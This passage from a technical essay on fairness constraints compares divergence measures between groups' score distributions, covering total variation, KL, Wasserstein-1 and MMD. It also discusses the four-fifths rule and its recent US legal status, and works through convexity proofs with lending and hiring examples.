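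The choice of divergence also determines whether the score's units matter. Converting the lender's probabilities to credit points changes Wasserstein-1 but not total variation, KL or, as long as the order stays the same, the Kolmogorov distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the lender's groups is 0.12 on the probability scale and 0.55 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses internally. Anyone setting a Wasserstein tolerance therefore has to specify the scale, which should be one where a one-unit difference matters about equally everywhere.

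Total variation and KL similarly depend on how scores are rounded. If the lender rounds to one decimal place, 0.50 and 0.51 become the same score and both measures fall to zero. If it instead splits scores into two bins at 0.505, total variation stays at 1. With finely graded scores, a tolerance on either measure should be stated along with the bins it applies to.

### What a limit on total variation or KL guarantees

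Suppose a bank approves an applicant with score *z* with probability *d*(*z*). Since *d* takes values between 0 and 1, it is one of total variation's test functions, so the groups' approval rates can differ by at most the total variation between their score distributions. This bound holds for every rule that uses only the score, and some rule attains it. Requiring TV at most ε is therefore the same as requiring that no such rule produces a gap above ε.

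The Kolmogorov distance gives that guarantee only for thresholds. Suppose the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in one group and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the other. The shares of the two groups above any threshold differ by at most 0.1. But a lender that markets an expensive loan to people who score 0.5 reaches 40% of one group and 20% of the other. A band lies between two thresholds, so the groups' shares within it can differ by up to twice the Kolmogorov distance.

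A more general result, the data-processing inequality, covers all f-divergences. Zhao and Gordon use it in this form: no processing of the scores, even randomised processing, can increase the divergence between the groups. A limit on the KL divergence between the groups' scores therefore also limits the KL divergence between the groups' decisions, if those are made from the scores alone. This guarantee does not cover decisions that also use other information. If two groups have identical score distributions but a loan officer sees each applicant's group and approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1, the approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

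Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on KL into a limit on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}\, .$$

Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality can use the smaller of the two KL values. For the lender this gives a bound of 0.242, somewhat above the true value of 0.20. Keeping KL below 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 is enough to keep every decision gap below 0.10. For a gap of 0.05 the limit is 0.005, so halving the acceptable gap means dividing the KL tolerance by four. Once KL exceeds 2, the bound is greater than 1 and is uninformative, because total variation is never more than 1.

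No such inequality holds in the other direction. Suppose group 1's scores are distributed like group 0's, except that 1% of group 1 get a score of 0.95, which nobody in group 0 gets. Total variation is 0.01, but KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) is infinite because the score 0.95 has probability zero under *P*₀.

The same example shows how much the direction of KL can matter, since KL(*P*₀‖*P*₁) is only 0.010. KL is infinite whenever the group listed first receives a score that the other never does. A designer who fears that group 1 will be shut out of the best scores should therefore limit KL(*P*₀‖*P*₁), because any finite limit requires group 1 to receive every score that group 0 does, at least occasionally. A limit on KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) alone allows group 1 to miss out on the best scores, provided the rest of the distribution is close enough. Limiting both directions protects both groups but rules out more policies.

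### What a limit on the other metrics guarantees

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the area between the cumulative distribution functions is the gap in approval rates averaged over all thresholds in that range. The lender's gap is 0.20 for 60% of these thresholds and zero for the rest, so the average is again 0.12. Jiang and colleagues computed essentially this average in their experiments, using a hundred thresholds.

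The Wasserstein-1 distance averages the gap in approval rates over all thresholds, so it can be small even when the gap is large at the threshold the lender uses. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the distance is only 0.01, but a cutoff of 0.505 approves all of one group and none of the other. With a distance of 0.01, the gap can exceed 0.10 on at most a tenth of the range of thresholds. This bound is reassuring if the threshold varies for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as the lender's funding, but it offers little protection if someone can choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

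The Wasserstein limit is more useful when the score has a gradual effect. Suppose the interest rate falls linearly from 20% at a score of 0 to 5% at a score of 1. The rate changes by 15 percentage points per unit of score, so a distance of 0.12 limits the difference in average rates to 1.8 points. The groups here differ by exactly that much, with group 0 paying 11.15% on average and group 1 paying 12.95%. The same limit applies to any pricing schedule whose rate never changes by more than 15 points per unit of score.

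Both guarantees are special cases of a utility interpretation of IPMs. Rychener and colleagues imagine people judging a scoring rule before birth, without knowing what features, group or preferences they will have. A test function describes how much a person would value each score, and its average in a group is the expected utility of belonging to that group. The IPM is at most ε exactly when these expected utilities differ by at most ε for every utility function in the generator. With the Kolmogorov distance, people care only about whether their score clears some threshold. With Wasserstein-1, a small change in score changes anyone's utility only slightly. With total variation, people may have any preferences, as long as the scores they value most and least differ in utility by at most one unit.

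From this Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance, which the standard definition of statistical parity uses. In general that seems right, but a designer usually knows something about what the score will do to people. If it sets a price, the relevant utilities are gradual, and if it feeds a cutoff they are steps. If nobody can say how others will use it, total variation is the cautious choice, because its generator contains all the step functions and, for scores between 0 and 1, every function that Wasserstein-1 allows, up to a constant that doesn't affect the gap. For such scores,

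$$W_1 \le \text{Kolmogorov distance} \le \mathrm{TV} .$$

What an MMD limit guarantees depends on the kernel. With the kernel *k*(*z*, *z*′) = *zz*′, MMD is simply the difference in average scores, and it is zero in the example from Han and colleagues even though the distributions differ. A constraint with that kernel does not require strong demographic parity even at ε = 0. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem, since its MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but the width still changes the value:

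| Width σ | Three-score lender | 0.50 against 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.283 | 0.887 |
| 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.003 |

A very narrow kernel treats any two distinct scores as unrelated, much as total variation does, while a very wide one barely distinguishes between scores. At a tolerance of 0.05, both cases in the first row fail and both in the last row pass. This pattern arises because, with a Gaussian kernel of width σ, MMD is at most √2 times the total variation and at most the Wasserstein-1 distance divided by σ. Neither inequality can be reversed to make a small MMD limit approval gaps, because the step function that represents an approval cutoff is discontinuous and so lies outside the Gaussian kernel's function space.

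MMD values have no natural unit, so a designer has to calibrate the tolerance on a difference that people can judge. For example, moving 5% of a group from a score of 0.2 to 0.8 produces an MMD of 0.066 with σ = 0.3. If that is the largest acceptable disparity, 0.066 is a reasonable starting tolerance, although other differences with the same MMD may seem more or less acceptable. The main reason to use MMD despite this inconvenience is that its closed form makes it easy to use as a training penalty.

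### Tolerances for yes/no decisions

When there are only two possible outcomes, total variation, the Kolmogorov distance and Wasserstein-1 all equal the gap between the two groups' selection rates. Any other IPM equals that gap times a constant, which is the largest difference between a test function's values at yes and no. KL divergence is not a multiple of the gap, and neither is the ratio of selection rates, which regulators and lawyers often use.

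Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and another selects 10% of men and 3% of women.

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | KL, averaged over women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 and 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.037 |

The first employer is worse by total variation, but the second is worse by KL and the ratio. Averaging over men instead of women raises the second employer's KL to 0.053 and leaves the first's at 0.020. Total variation measures how many more women would have to be selected for the rates to match, which is 10 in every 100 at the first employer and 7 at the second. The ratio compares a woman's chance of selection with a man's, and at the second employer hers is less than a third of his. For small differences, KL is roughly the squared gap divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the selection rate, so the same gap gives a larger KL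 when selection is rare or nearly universal.

Even if the three measures allow the same lowest rate at one point, their limits quickly differ elsewhere. The next table uses tolerances that each allow the worse-off group a rate as low as 40% when the better-off group's rate is 50%, and shows the lowest rate each allows when the better-off group's rate is higher or lower.

| Higher rate | Lowest rate with TV ≤ 0.10 | With KL ≤ 0.02 | With ratio ≥ 0.80 |
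|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 83.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 4.6% | 8% |

The bottom row shows that a total variation tolerance of 0.10 allows an employer who hires one in ten male applicants to hire no women at all. Anyone setting a tolerance on a gap should compare it with the selection rate, not only with zero.

The ratio's weakness, shown in the top row, is that it depends on which outcome counts as selection. An employer that rejects 10% of men and 28% of women passes, because the acceptance rate for women, 72%, is four fifths of the 90% rate for men. Total variation and KL have the same value whether they are computed for rejections or acceptances. The relative metric that Dwork and colleagues proposed deals with the problem by limiting the log ratio for every outcome, including rejection.

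### The four-fifths rule in US law

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. Under the Guidelines, the agencies compare selection rates across race, sex and ethnic groups, and generally regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. They consider a hiring test with an adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, normally by validating the test, which means showing that it relates to job performance.

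According to the text, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

The ratio has never been a test of legality, though software developers often treat it as one. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace it to a rule of thumb for deciding which employers the agencies should look at. The Supreme Court described it the same way in 1988. A ratio below four fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. Even after that finding, the employer can answer that the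 practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative.

Courts prefer other tests partly because the ratio ignores sample size. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both ratios are 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have found an adverse impact on men. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* also reports calculations in which the rule often makes large errors, both finding disparities that are due to chance and missing real ones.

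The federal government turned against the framework in 2025 and 2026. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on June 9, 2026, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to take race into account. It would limit liability to disparities that point to likely intentional discrimination.

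The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts (CWC, *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*), so employers can still lose a disparate-impact case (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026. The EEOC then sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule was still in effect, though the EEOC was trying to repeal it.

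In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that retrains a hiring model to bring a racial gap within ε would seem to be doing this. Courts may not accept this view, but it means that a fairness constraint can create legal risk as well as reduce it.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older legal test of whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows argues that this test is one of the few existing checks on automated tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. A limit on a divergence can flag a model for scrutiny, but evidence that the model predicts job performance has to come from elsewhere.

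### More than two groups

With several groups, a designer can limit the divergence between every pair. Five age groups make ten pairs, and twenty groups make 190. The alternative is to require every group to be close to one common distribution *Q*, the centre, which needs only one constraint per group. If the measure obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation and every IPM do, a radius of ε/2 is enough:

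$$D(P_j,P_k) \le D(P_j,Q) + D(Q,P_k) \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon .$$

For two groups, the centre and pairwise versions are equivalent, because an even mixture of the two distributions is halfway between them. For three or more, the centre version can be stricter. Suppose three groups have the same score distribution, except that 10% of each group gets a score that no other group gets. Every pair has a total variation of 0.10, but the best centre is 0.067 from each group, so a radius of 0.05 rejects a policy that satisfies every pairwise limit of 0.10. The Kolmogorov distance doesn't have this problem. At each threshold, the centre can take the midpoint between the highest and lowest cumulative fractions among the groups, which is within half the largest gap of every group's fraction.

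The designer must also decide whether the centre is free or fixed. A free centre can be any distribution, so the designer chooses it together with the policy, and it favours no group. A centre fixed at the whole population's distribution, as in Kock and Preinerstorfer's penalty, is closer to the distributions of large groups than to those of small ones.

KL divergence needs more care because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in another scores 0.51, each group's KL divergence from the even mixture is only 0.693, but the divergence between the groups is infinite. Limiting each group's KL divergence from a centre *Q* therefore doesn't limit the divergence between groups, but it does limit their total variation distance. If KL(*P*ₖ‖*Q*) is at most *r* for every group, Pinsker's inequality puts each group within √(*r*/2) of the centre in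 total variation, so any two groups are within √(2*r*) of each other. Guaranteeing a total variation gap of at most 0.10 this way requires *r* = 0.005, compared with 0.02 when the KL limit applies directly to pairs.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* limits the mutual information between score and group. This is the average KL divergence of the groups' score distributions from the population's, weighted by group share, so it depends on the group shares as well as the score distributions. For the three-score lender, it is 0.030 if the groups are equally large and 0.011 if group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants. A fixed tolerance on mutual information therefore protects a small minority less than a large one. A designer who wants equal protection should limit each group's divergence separately.

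## Checking that the constraint is convex, and in which variable

Whether a limit on a divergence is convex depends on which variable changes. An auditor varies the population, a lender varies the policy, and an engineer varies a model's weights. The same limit on total variation can be convex in the population but non-convex in the weights.

A constraint is convex if the divergence is jointly convex and the variable affects the score distributions linearly. Joint convexity means that mixing two pairs of distributions in the same proportions never gives a divergence above the mixture of the two original values:

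$$D\big(\lambda P + (1-\lambda)P',\ \lambda Q + (1-\lambda)Q'\big) \le \lambda D(P,Q) + (1-\lambda) D(P',Q') .$$

When the score distributions depend linearly on the population or the policy, mixing two populations or two policies mixes their score distributions in the same proportions. A divergence that is jointly convex in the score distributions is then also convex in the population or the policy. Total variation, KL divergence and every IPM are jointly convex, so they give a non-convex constraint only when the score distributions depend non-linearly on the variable.

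### Pooling two populations

Take a fixed scoring rule *h*, and let μ be the distribution of features in one group. The fraction of the group with score *z* is

$$P(z) = \sum_{x:\, h(x)=z} \mu(x) .$$

This distribution is called the pushforward of μ through *h*. It is linear in μ because it only adds up values of μ. This holds even if *h* is as complicated as a neural network, since *h* only determines which people are counted under which score.

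Suppose the three-score lender has a north branch and a south branch, which use the same rule and see equal numbers of applicants. Half of the applicants at each branch belong to each group. The north branch has the score distributions used so far, and group 1 does better in the south:

| Score | Group 0, both branches | Group 1, north | Group 1, south | Group 1, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
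| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

For every measure, the pooled value is below the average of the two branches:

| Measure | North | South | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| KL, group 1 from group 0 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.008 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Squared MMD, σ = 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.004 |

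The pooled values are low because group 1 is behind in the north and ahead in the south, so the gaps partly cancel. Convexity guarantees only that pooling can't make the disparity larger than the average. Pooling can still hide a disparity, and an auditor who sees only the lender's combined data could miss the problem in the north.

### Total variation and other IPMs

Each test function ψ gives a difference between two averages, which is linear in the pair of distributions. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a mixture is at most the mixture of the absolute values. Writing *P*λ and *Q*λ for the mixed distributions,

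$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}\psi - \mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda}\psi\big| \le \lambda\big|\mathbb{E}_{P}\psi - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\psi\big| + (1-\lambda)\big|\mathbb{E}_{P'}\psi - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}\psi\big| \le \lambda D(P,Q) + (1-\lambda)D(P',Q') .$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on ψ, so it bounds the largest difference over all test functions, which is the IPM of the mixture. In the lender's data, the function that is 1 at a score of 0.2 and 0 elsewhere gives a difference of 0.2 in the north, −0.1 in the south and 0.05 when the two are pooled.

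The proof holds for any set of test functions, so it covers total variation, the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein-1 distances, and MMD with any kernel.

### KL divergence and other f-divergences

The usual proof for KL divergence rests on the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and positive numbers *b*₁, *b*₂,

$$(a_1+a_2)\ln\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2} \le a_1\ln\frac{a_1}{b_1} + a_2\ln\frac{a_2}{b_2} .$$

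To apply the log-sum inequality at a score *z*, set *a*₁ = λ*P*(*z*), *b*₁ = λ*Q*(*z*), *a*₂ = (1 − λ)*P*′(*z*) and *b*₂ = (1 − λ)*Q*′(*z*). The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the right. Summing the inequalities over all scores gives joint convexity. At a score of 0.2, for example, the north contributes 0.4 ln 2 = 0.277 and the south 0.1 ln 0.5 = −0.069. Their average is 0.104, which is larger than the pooled contribution of 0.25 ln 1.25 = 0.056.

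The inequality still holds when some scores have zero probability. If KL is infinite at either branch, the inequality holds trivially. If KL is finite at both, it is also finite for the pooled data, because any score that nobody in group 0 gets at either branch is one that nobody in group 1 gets either.

A second proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) gives as

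$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_{\varphi}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\varphi}]\big\},$$

where φ ranges over bounded functions of the score. For a fixed φ, the average under *P* is linear in *P*. The average of *e*^φ under *Q* is linear in *Q*, and minus the logarithm of a linear function is convex. Each φ therefore gives a convex function of the pair, and a supremum of convex functions is convex.

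The Donsker–Varadhan formula also gives a lower bound on KL for any φ. In the north, taking φ to be 0.5, 0 and −0.5 at the three scores gives a bound of 0.119. The best choice is the log ratio of the two probabilities, which gives the exact KL of 0.124.

The log-sum proof extends to every f-divergence. Each score contributes *q f*(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are its probabilities in the two groups. This expression is the perspective function of *f*. Suppose (*p*, *q*) is a mixture of (*p*₁, *q*₁) and (*p*₂, *q*₂), with weights λ and 1 − λ. Then the ratio *p*/*q* is a weighted average of the two original ratios:

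$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{\lambda q_1}{q}\cdot\frac{p_1}{q_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)q_2}{q}\cdot\frac{p_2}{q_2} .$$

The two weights sum to 1, so convexity of *f* gives an upper bound on *f*(*p*/*q*). Multiplying that bound by *q* gives

$$q f\!\left(\frac{p}{q}\right) \le \lambda\, q_1 f\!\left(\frac{p_1}{q_1}\right) + (1-\lambda)\, q_2 f\!\left(\frac{p_2}{q_2}\right) ,$$

and adding up over scores completes the proof. *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (2017) proves the result this way for general distributions, including continuous ones. With *f*(*t*) = *t* ln *t*, the inequality is the log-sum inequality again, and with |*t* − 1|/2 it gives another proof for total variation.

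*Sum-of-Squares Relaxations for Information Theory and Variational Inference* (2022) writes any f-divergence as a supremum of linear functions of the two distributions, which is also the form of an IPM. An IPM applies the same test function to both groups, while an f-divergence uses a pair of functions, one for each group, linked by a condition that depends on *f*.

### Squared MMD

MMD is an IPM, so it is convex, and squaring a non-negative convex function keeps it convex. A direct calculation also shows by how much the pooled value falls below the average. Write *d* for the vector of differences between the two groups' probabilities, and *K* for the matrix of kernel values between scores. Then

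$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = d^{\top} K d .$$

A kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that this expression is never negative for any *d*. If two populations have difference vectors *d* and *e*, the mixture has λ*d* + (1 − λ)*e*, and expanding the squares shows that the average exceeds the mixture's value by exactly

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,(d-e)^{\top} K (d-e) \ge 0 .$$

For the two branches, *d* − *e* is (0.3, 0, −0.3), and the formula gives 0.039, the difference between 0.043 and 0.004 in the table. The excess is zero when the branches have the same gaps at every score.

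### One population and two scoring rules

Chen and colleagues state their three convexity results for a slightly different comparison. They draw features *X* from a single distribution *Q* and compare the distributions of π₁(*X*) and π₀(*X*), where π₁ is the scoring rule the policy applies to group 1 and π₀ is the rule it applies to group 0. This comparison measures how the scores of one population would change if the policy treated everyone as a member of group 1 instead of group 0.

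This comparison ignores differences between the groups' features. If the three-score lender applies the same rule to both groups, π₁ and π₀ are identical and the divergence is zero for any *Q*, even though the total variation between the groups' actual scores is 0.20. The two comparisons agree when features are independent of group. Otherwise, checking strong demographic parity requires a separate feature distribution for each group.

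Their arguments for total variation and IPMs are correct. For any set of scores *B*, the difference between the probabilities that π₁(*X*) and π₀(*X*) fall in *B* is linear in *Q*. Total variation is the largest absolute value of these differences, so it is convex in *Q*. The same reasoning applies to IPMs, which use other test functions.

The argument for KL divergence contains a mistake. Chen and colleagues write the divergence as

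$$\int \pi_1(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\;Q(dx) ,$$

and conclude that it is convex because it is linear in *Q*. The integral is linear, but it isn't the KL divergence between the score distributions. Suppose π₁ gives everyone 0.2 and π₀ gives everyone 0.5. The integral is then 0.2 ln 0.4 = −0.18, and a divergence can't be negative. The true KL divergence is infinite, because the two rules never give the same score.

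If π₁ is at or below π₀ for everyone, the integral in the mistaken formula is zero or negative, so the policy passes at any tolerance. An auditor who used the formula could approve a policy that gives every applicant a lower chance of a loan for belonging to group 1.

The formula treats π₁(*x*) and π₀(*x*) as probabilities of having features *x*, when they are probabilities of receiving treatment. Adding the missing term for people who go untreated,

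$$(1-\pi_1(x))\ln\frac{1-\pi_1(x)}{1-\pi_0(x)} ,$$

gives 0.19 in the example. This is the KL divergence between the two treatment decisions for a person with given features. Its average over *Q* is linear and never negative, but it still doesn't compare score distributions. Suppose features take the values 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, π₁(*x*) = *x* and π₀(*x*) = 1 − *x*. Both rules give half the population 0.2 and the other half 0.8, so the KL divergence between the score distributions is zero. The average over individuals is 0.83.

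Chen and colleagues nevertheless reach the right conclusion. Both score distributions are pushforwards of *Q*, so both are linear in *Q*. KL divergence is jointly convex, so it is convex in *Q*. It isn't linear in *Q*, though, and a linear constraint would have been easier to handle.

The same pair of rules shows a similar mistake about the Wasserstein-1 distance. The paper's test relies on the claim that this distance equals the average of |π₁(*X*) − π₀(*X*)|. For the rules *x* and 1 − *x*, the distance is zero but the average is 0.6. In general, the average is only an upper bound on the distance, because it counts the full change in each person's score from one rule to the other, even when less movement would turn one distribution into the other. Both quantities are convex in *Q*, but a limit on the average rules out more populations than the same limit on the distance.

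### Why the group shares must stay fixed

An auditor may want to vary the joint distribution of score and group, which I write as *J* only in the formula below, instead of varying each group's distribution separately. The score distribution of group 1 is then a fraction:

$$P_1(z) = \frac{J(z,\,1)}{\sum_{z'} J(z',\,1)} .$$

The denominator is the group share. If every population considered has the same group shares, the denominator is constant and *P*₁ is linear in the joint distribution. If the shares vary, linearity and convexity both fail.

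Suppose 90% of population A belongs to group 1 and everyone scores 0. Only 10% of population B belongs to group 1 and everyone scores 1. In each population the two groups have identical scores, so total variation is zero. Now pool 50 people from each:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| From A, score 0 | 45 | 5 |
| From B, score 1 | 5 | 45 |
| Share scoring 1 | 10% | 90% |

The total variation between the groups' scores in the mixture is 0.8, while convexity would require zero. Any other divergence would also violate convexity, because it is zero in A and in B but positive in the mixture, where the groups' scores differ.

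*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives almost the same example. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. One bank's customers are 90% women and another's are 90% men. The model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Each bank treats men and women alike, but across both banks the mutual information between approval and gender is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

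They prove that if every bank has the same group shares, zero disparity at each bank implies zero disparity overall. Under the same condition, joint convexity gives a stronger result for total variation. The overall total variation is at most the average across banks, so the overall disparity is limited even when the banks are only approximately fair.

If the shares differ, the triangle inequality still gives a bound. Let *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ be the fractions of groups 1 and 0 who use bank *s*. Then

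$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) \le \mathrm{TV}(a,b) + \sum_s b_s\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{1,s},P_{0,s}) .$$

The sum is the average disparity within banks, and TV(*a*, *b*) measures how differently the groups are spread across the banks. In the example, the sum is zero and TV(*a*, *b*) is 0.8, which equals the overall disparity. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) proves a similar bound in terms of local disparity and how much the organisations' data differ.

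The same effect occurs in Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates the paradox with the best-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had the higher admission rate in all but two of the departments shown. Men and women had applied to different departments, and some departments admitted a much larger fraction of applicants than others. Each department corresponds to one of the populations above, with its own share of women and its own typical outcome.

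Disparities can also cancel out. In another example from Hamman and Dutta, one bank approves only men and the other only women, and both have equal numbers of men and women. The overall approval rates are equal, although each bank discriminates as much as possible. Convexity allows a mixture to be fairer than its parts, so a regulator who cares about fairness both within each bank and overall needs a limit at each level. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) puts both sets of limits into one linear program, with a tolerance for each organisation and another for the whole population.

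The problem arises particularly for auditors. In *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020) look for the population closest to the observed data in which a given classifier would be fair. They note that the set of such populations is not convex, because the criterion compares fractions whose denominators depend on the population. They therefore assign an infinite distance to any change in a person's group or recorded outcome. Any population at a finite distance then has the same share of people with each group and outcome as the data, so the denominators are fixed and the fairness condition is linear in the population.

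Equal opportunity and equalised odds condition on the outcome as well as on group membership. Equal opportunity therefore requires fixing the fraction of the population that belongs to each group and repays, not just the group sizes, because these fractions are the denominators of the conditional probabilities.

Fixing the shares makes sense if the auditor trusts the records of group and outcome. Otherwise, the auditor can try a range of shares and solve a convex problem for each. With two groups and statistical parity, this means searching over one number, the share of group 1.

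Mutual information is not convex in the group shares, even when the group score distributions are fixed. For the north branch, it is 0.030 with groups of equal size and zero if all applicants belong to one group, so the value at the midpoint is above the average of the values at the endpoints.

These problems arise when a policy changes the shares, for example when an employer's recruitment drive changes who applies, but not when a lender compares policies for a fixed pool of applicants.

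### Mixing policies

Now hold the population fixed and vary the policy. A randomised policy gives a person with features *x* in group *g* the score or decision *z* with probability π(*z* | *x*, *g*). The group's score distribution is

$$P_g(z) = \sum_x \Pr(x \mid g)\,\pi(z \mid x, g) ,$$

which is linear in these probabilities. Total variation, KL divergence, squared MMD and every IPM are therefore convex in a randomised policy, whether or not it may use group.

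In *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) use this argument to repair an existing classifier without retraining it. A pre-processor randomly replaces a person's features before the classifier sees them. A post-processor randomly changes the classifier's decision, with probabilities that can depend on group. In both cases the distribution of final decisions is linear in the probabilities the designer chooses, so any f-divergence is convex in them. An earlier pre-processing method by the same researchers led to a non-convex problem, with no guarantee that the algorithm would converge.

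For instance, suppose a classifier approves 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, and a post-processor approves each rejected member of group 1 with probability *q*. Group 1's approval rate becomes 0.3 + 0.7*q*, so the total variation between the groups is |0.2 − 0.7*q*|. This falls in a straight line to zero at *q* = 2/7, about 0.29, and then rises, so it has no other local minimum.

Hamman and Dutta obtain a convex problem in a similar way. They optimise over the joint distribution of group, bank, true outcome and prediction, holding the distribution of the first three fixed. This amounts to choosing a randomised predictor for each combination of group, bank and true outcome. Error is linear in the joint distribution, and both the overall and the within-bank mutual information are convex in it. Because the predictor can depend on the true outcome, which is unavailable to any real model, the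 solution gives an upper limit on the accuracy any method can reach at given tolerances.

The four-fifths rule also gives a convex constraint, even though the ratio of selection rates is not a convex function. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the two rates, the rule requires *r*₁ ≥ 0.8 *r*₀ and *r*₀ ≥ 0.8 *r*₁. Both inequalities are linear in the policy's probabilities, so standard solvers can handle them.

### Averaging scores

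Most scoring rules assign each person one number without randomising, and a designer who wants to combine two of them would naturally average their scores. Averaging differs from tossing a coin to decide which rule to apply, and it can turn two fair rules into an unfair one.

Suppose a feature *x* is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half. Rule one gives everyone the score *x*. Rule two gives *x* to members of group 0 and 1 − *x* to members of group 1. Under both rules, half of each group scores 0 and half scores 1, so total variation is zero. Combining them gives:

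| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each person | Half score 0, half score 1 | Half score 0, half score 1 | 0 |
| Average the two scores | Half score 0, half score 1 | Everyone scores 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the two rules leaves the scores in group 0 unchanged, because the rules agree there. In group 1, one rule gives 0 whenever the other gives 1, so everyone gets 0.5, which neither rule assigns. The Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0 to 0.5, and KL becomes infinite in both directions.

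The average of a test function ψ over a group is the average of ψ(*h*(*X*)), which is linear in the scoring function *h* only if ψ is a straight line. A limit on the difference between the groups' average scores is therefore convex in *h*. In the example, these averages are 0.5 throughout. Total variation, Wasserstein-1 and Gaussian MMD also use curved or stepped test functions, so limits on them are not guaranteed to be convex in *h*. For Wasserstein-1, averaging two scoring functions by rank within each group, instead of person by person, restores convexity because the distance is convex in the groups' quantile functions.

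When the score is itself a probability of treatment, a limit on the gap in treatment rates is convex, because averaging two policies' treatment probabilities has the same effect on treatment as tossing a coin to choose between the policies. But a limit on the divergence between the groups' distributions of those probabilities is not convex. In the example, the averaged rule treats half of each group, but everyone in group 1 has a treatment probability of one half, while each member of group 0 has a probability of 0 or 1, depending on their features.

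### Changing the weights of a model

The counterexample doesn't require the model to use group membership. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equal to 1 for half of each group. In group 0 they are always equal, and in group 1 they are always opposite. A linear model gives everyone the score *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The score is *c* or *c* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ in group 0, and *c* + *w*₁ or *c* + *w*₂ in group 1. The distributions match only if at least one weight is zero.

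On a graph of *w*₁ against *w*₂, the fair models form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. Moving from one line to the other without breaking the constraint requires passing through the crossing, where everyone gets the same score.

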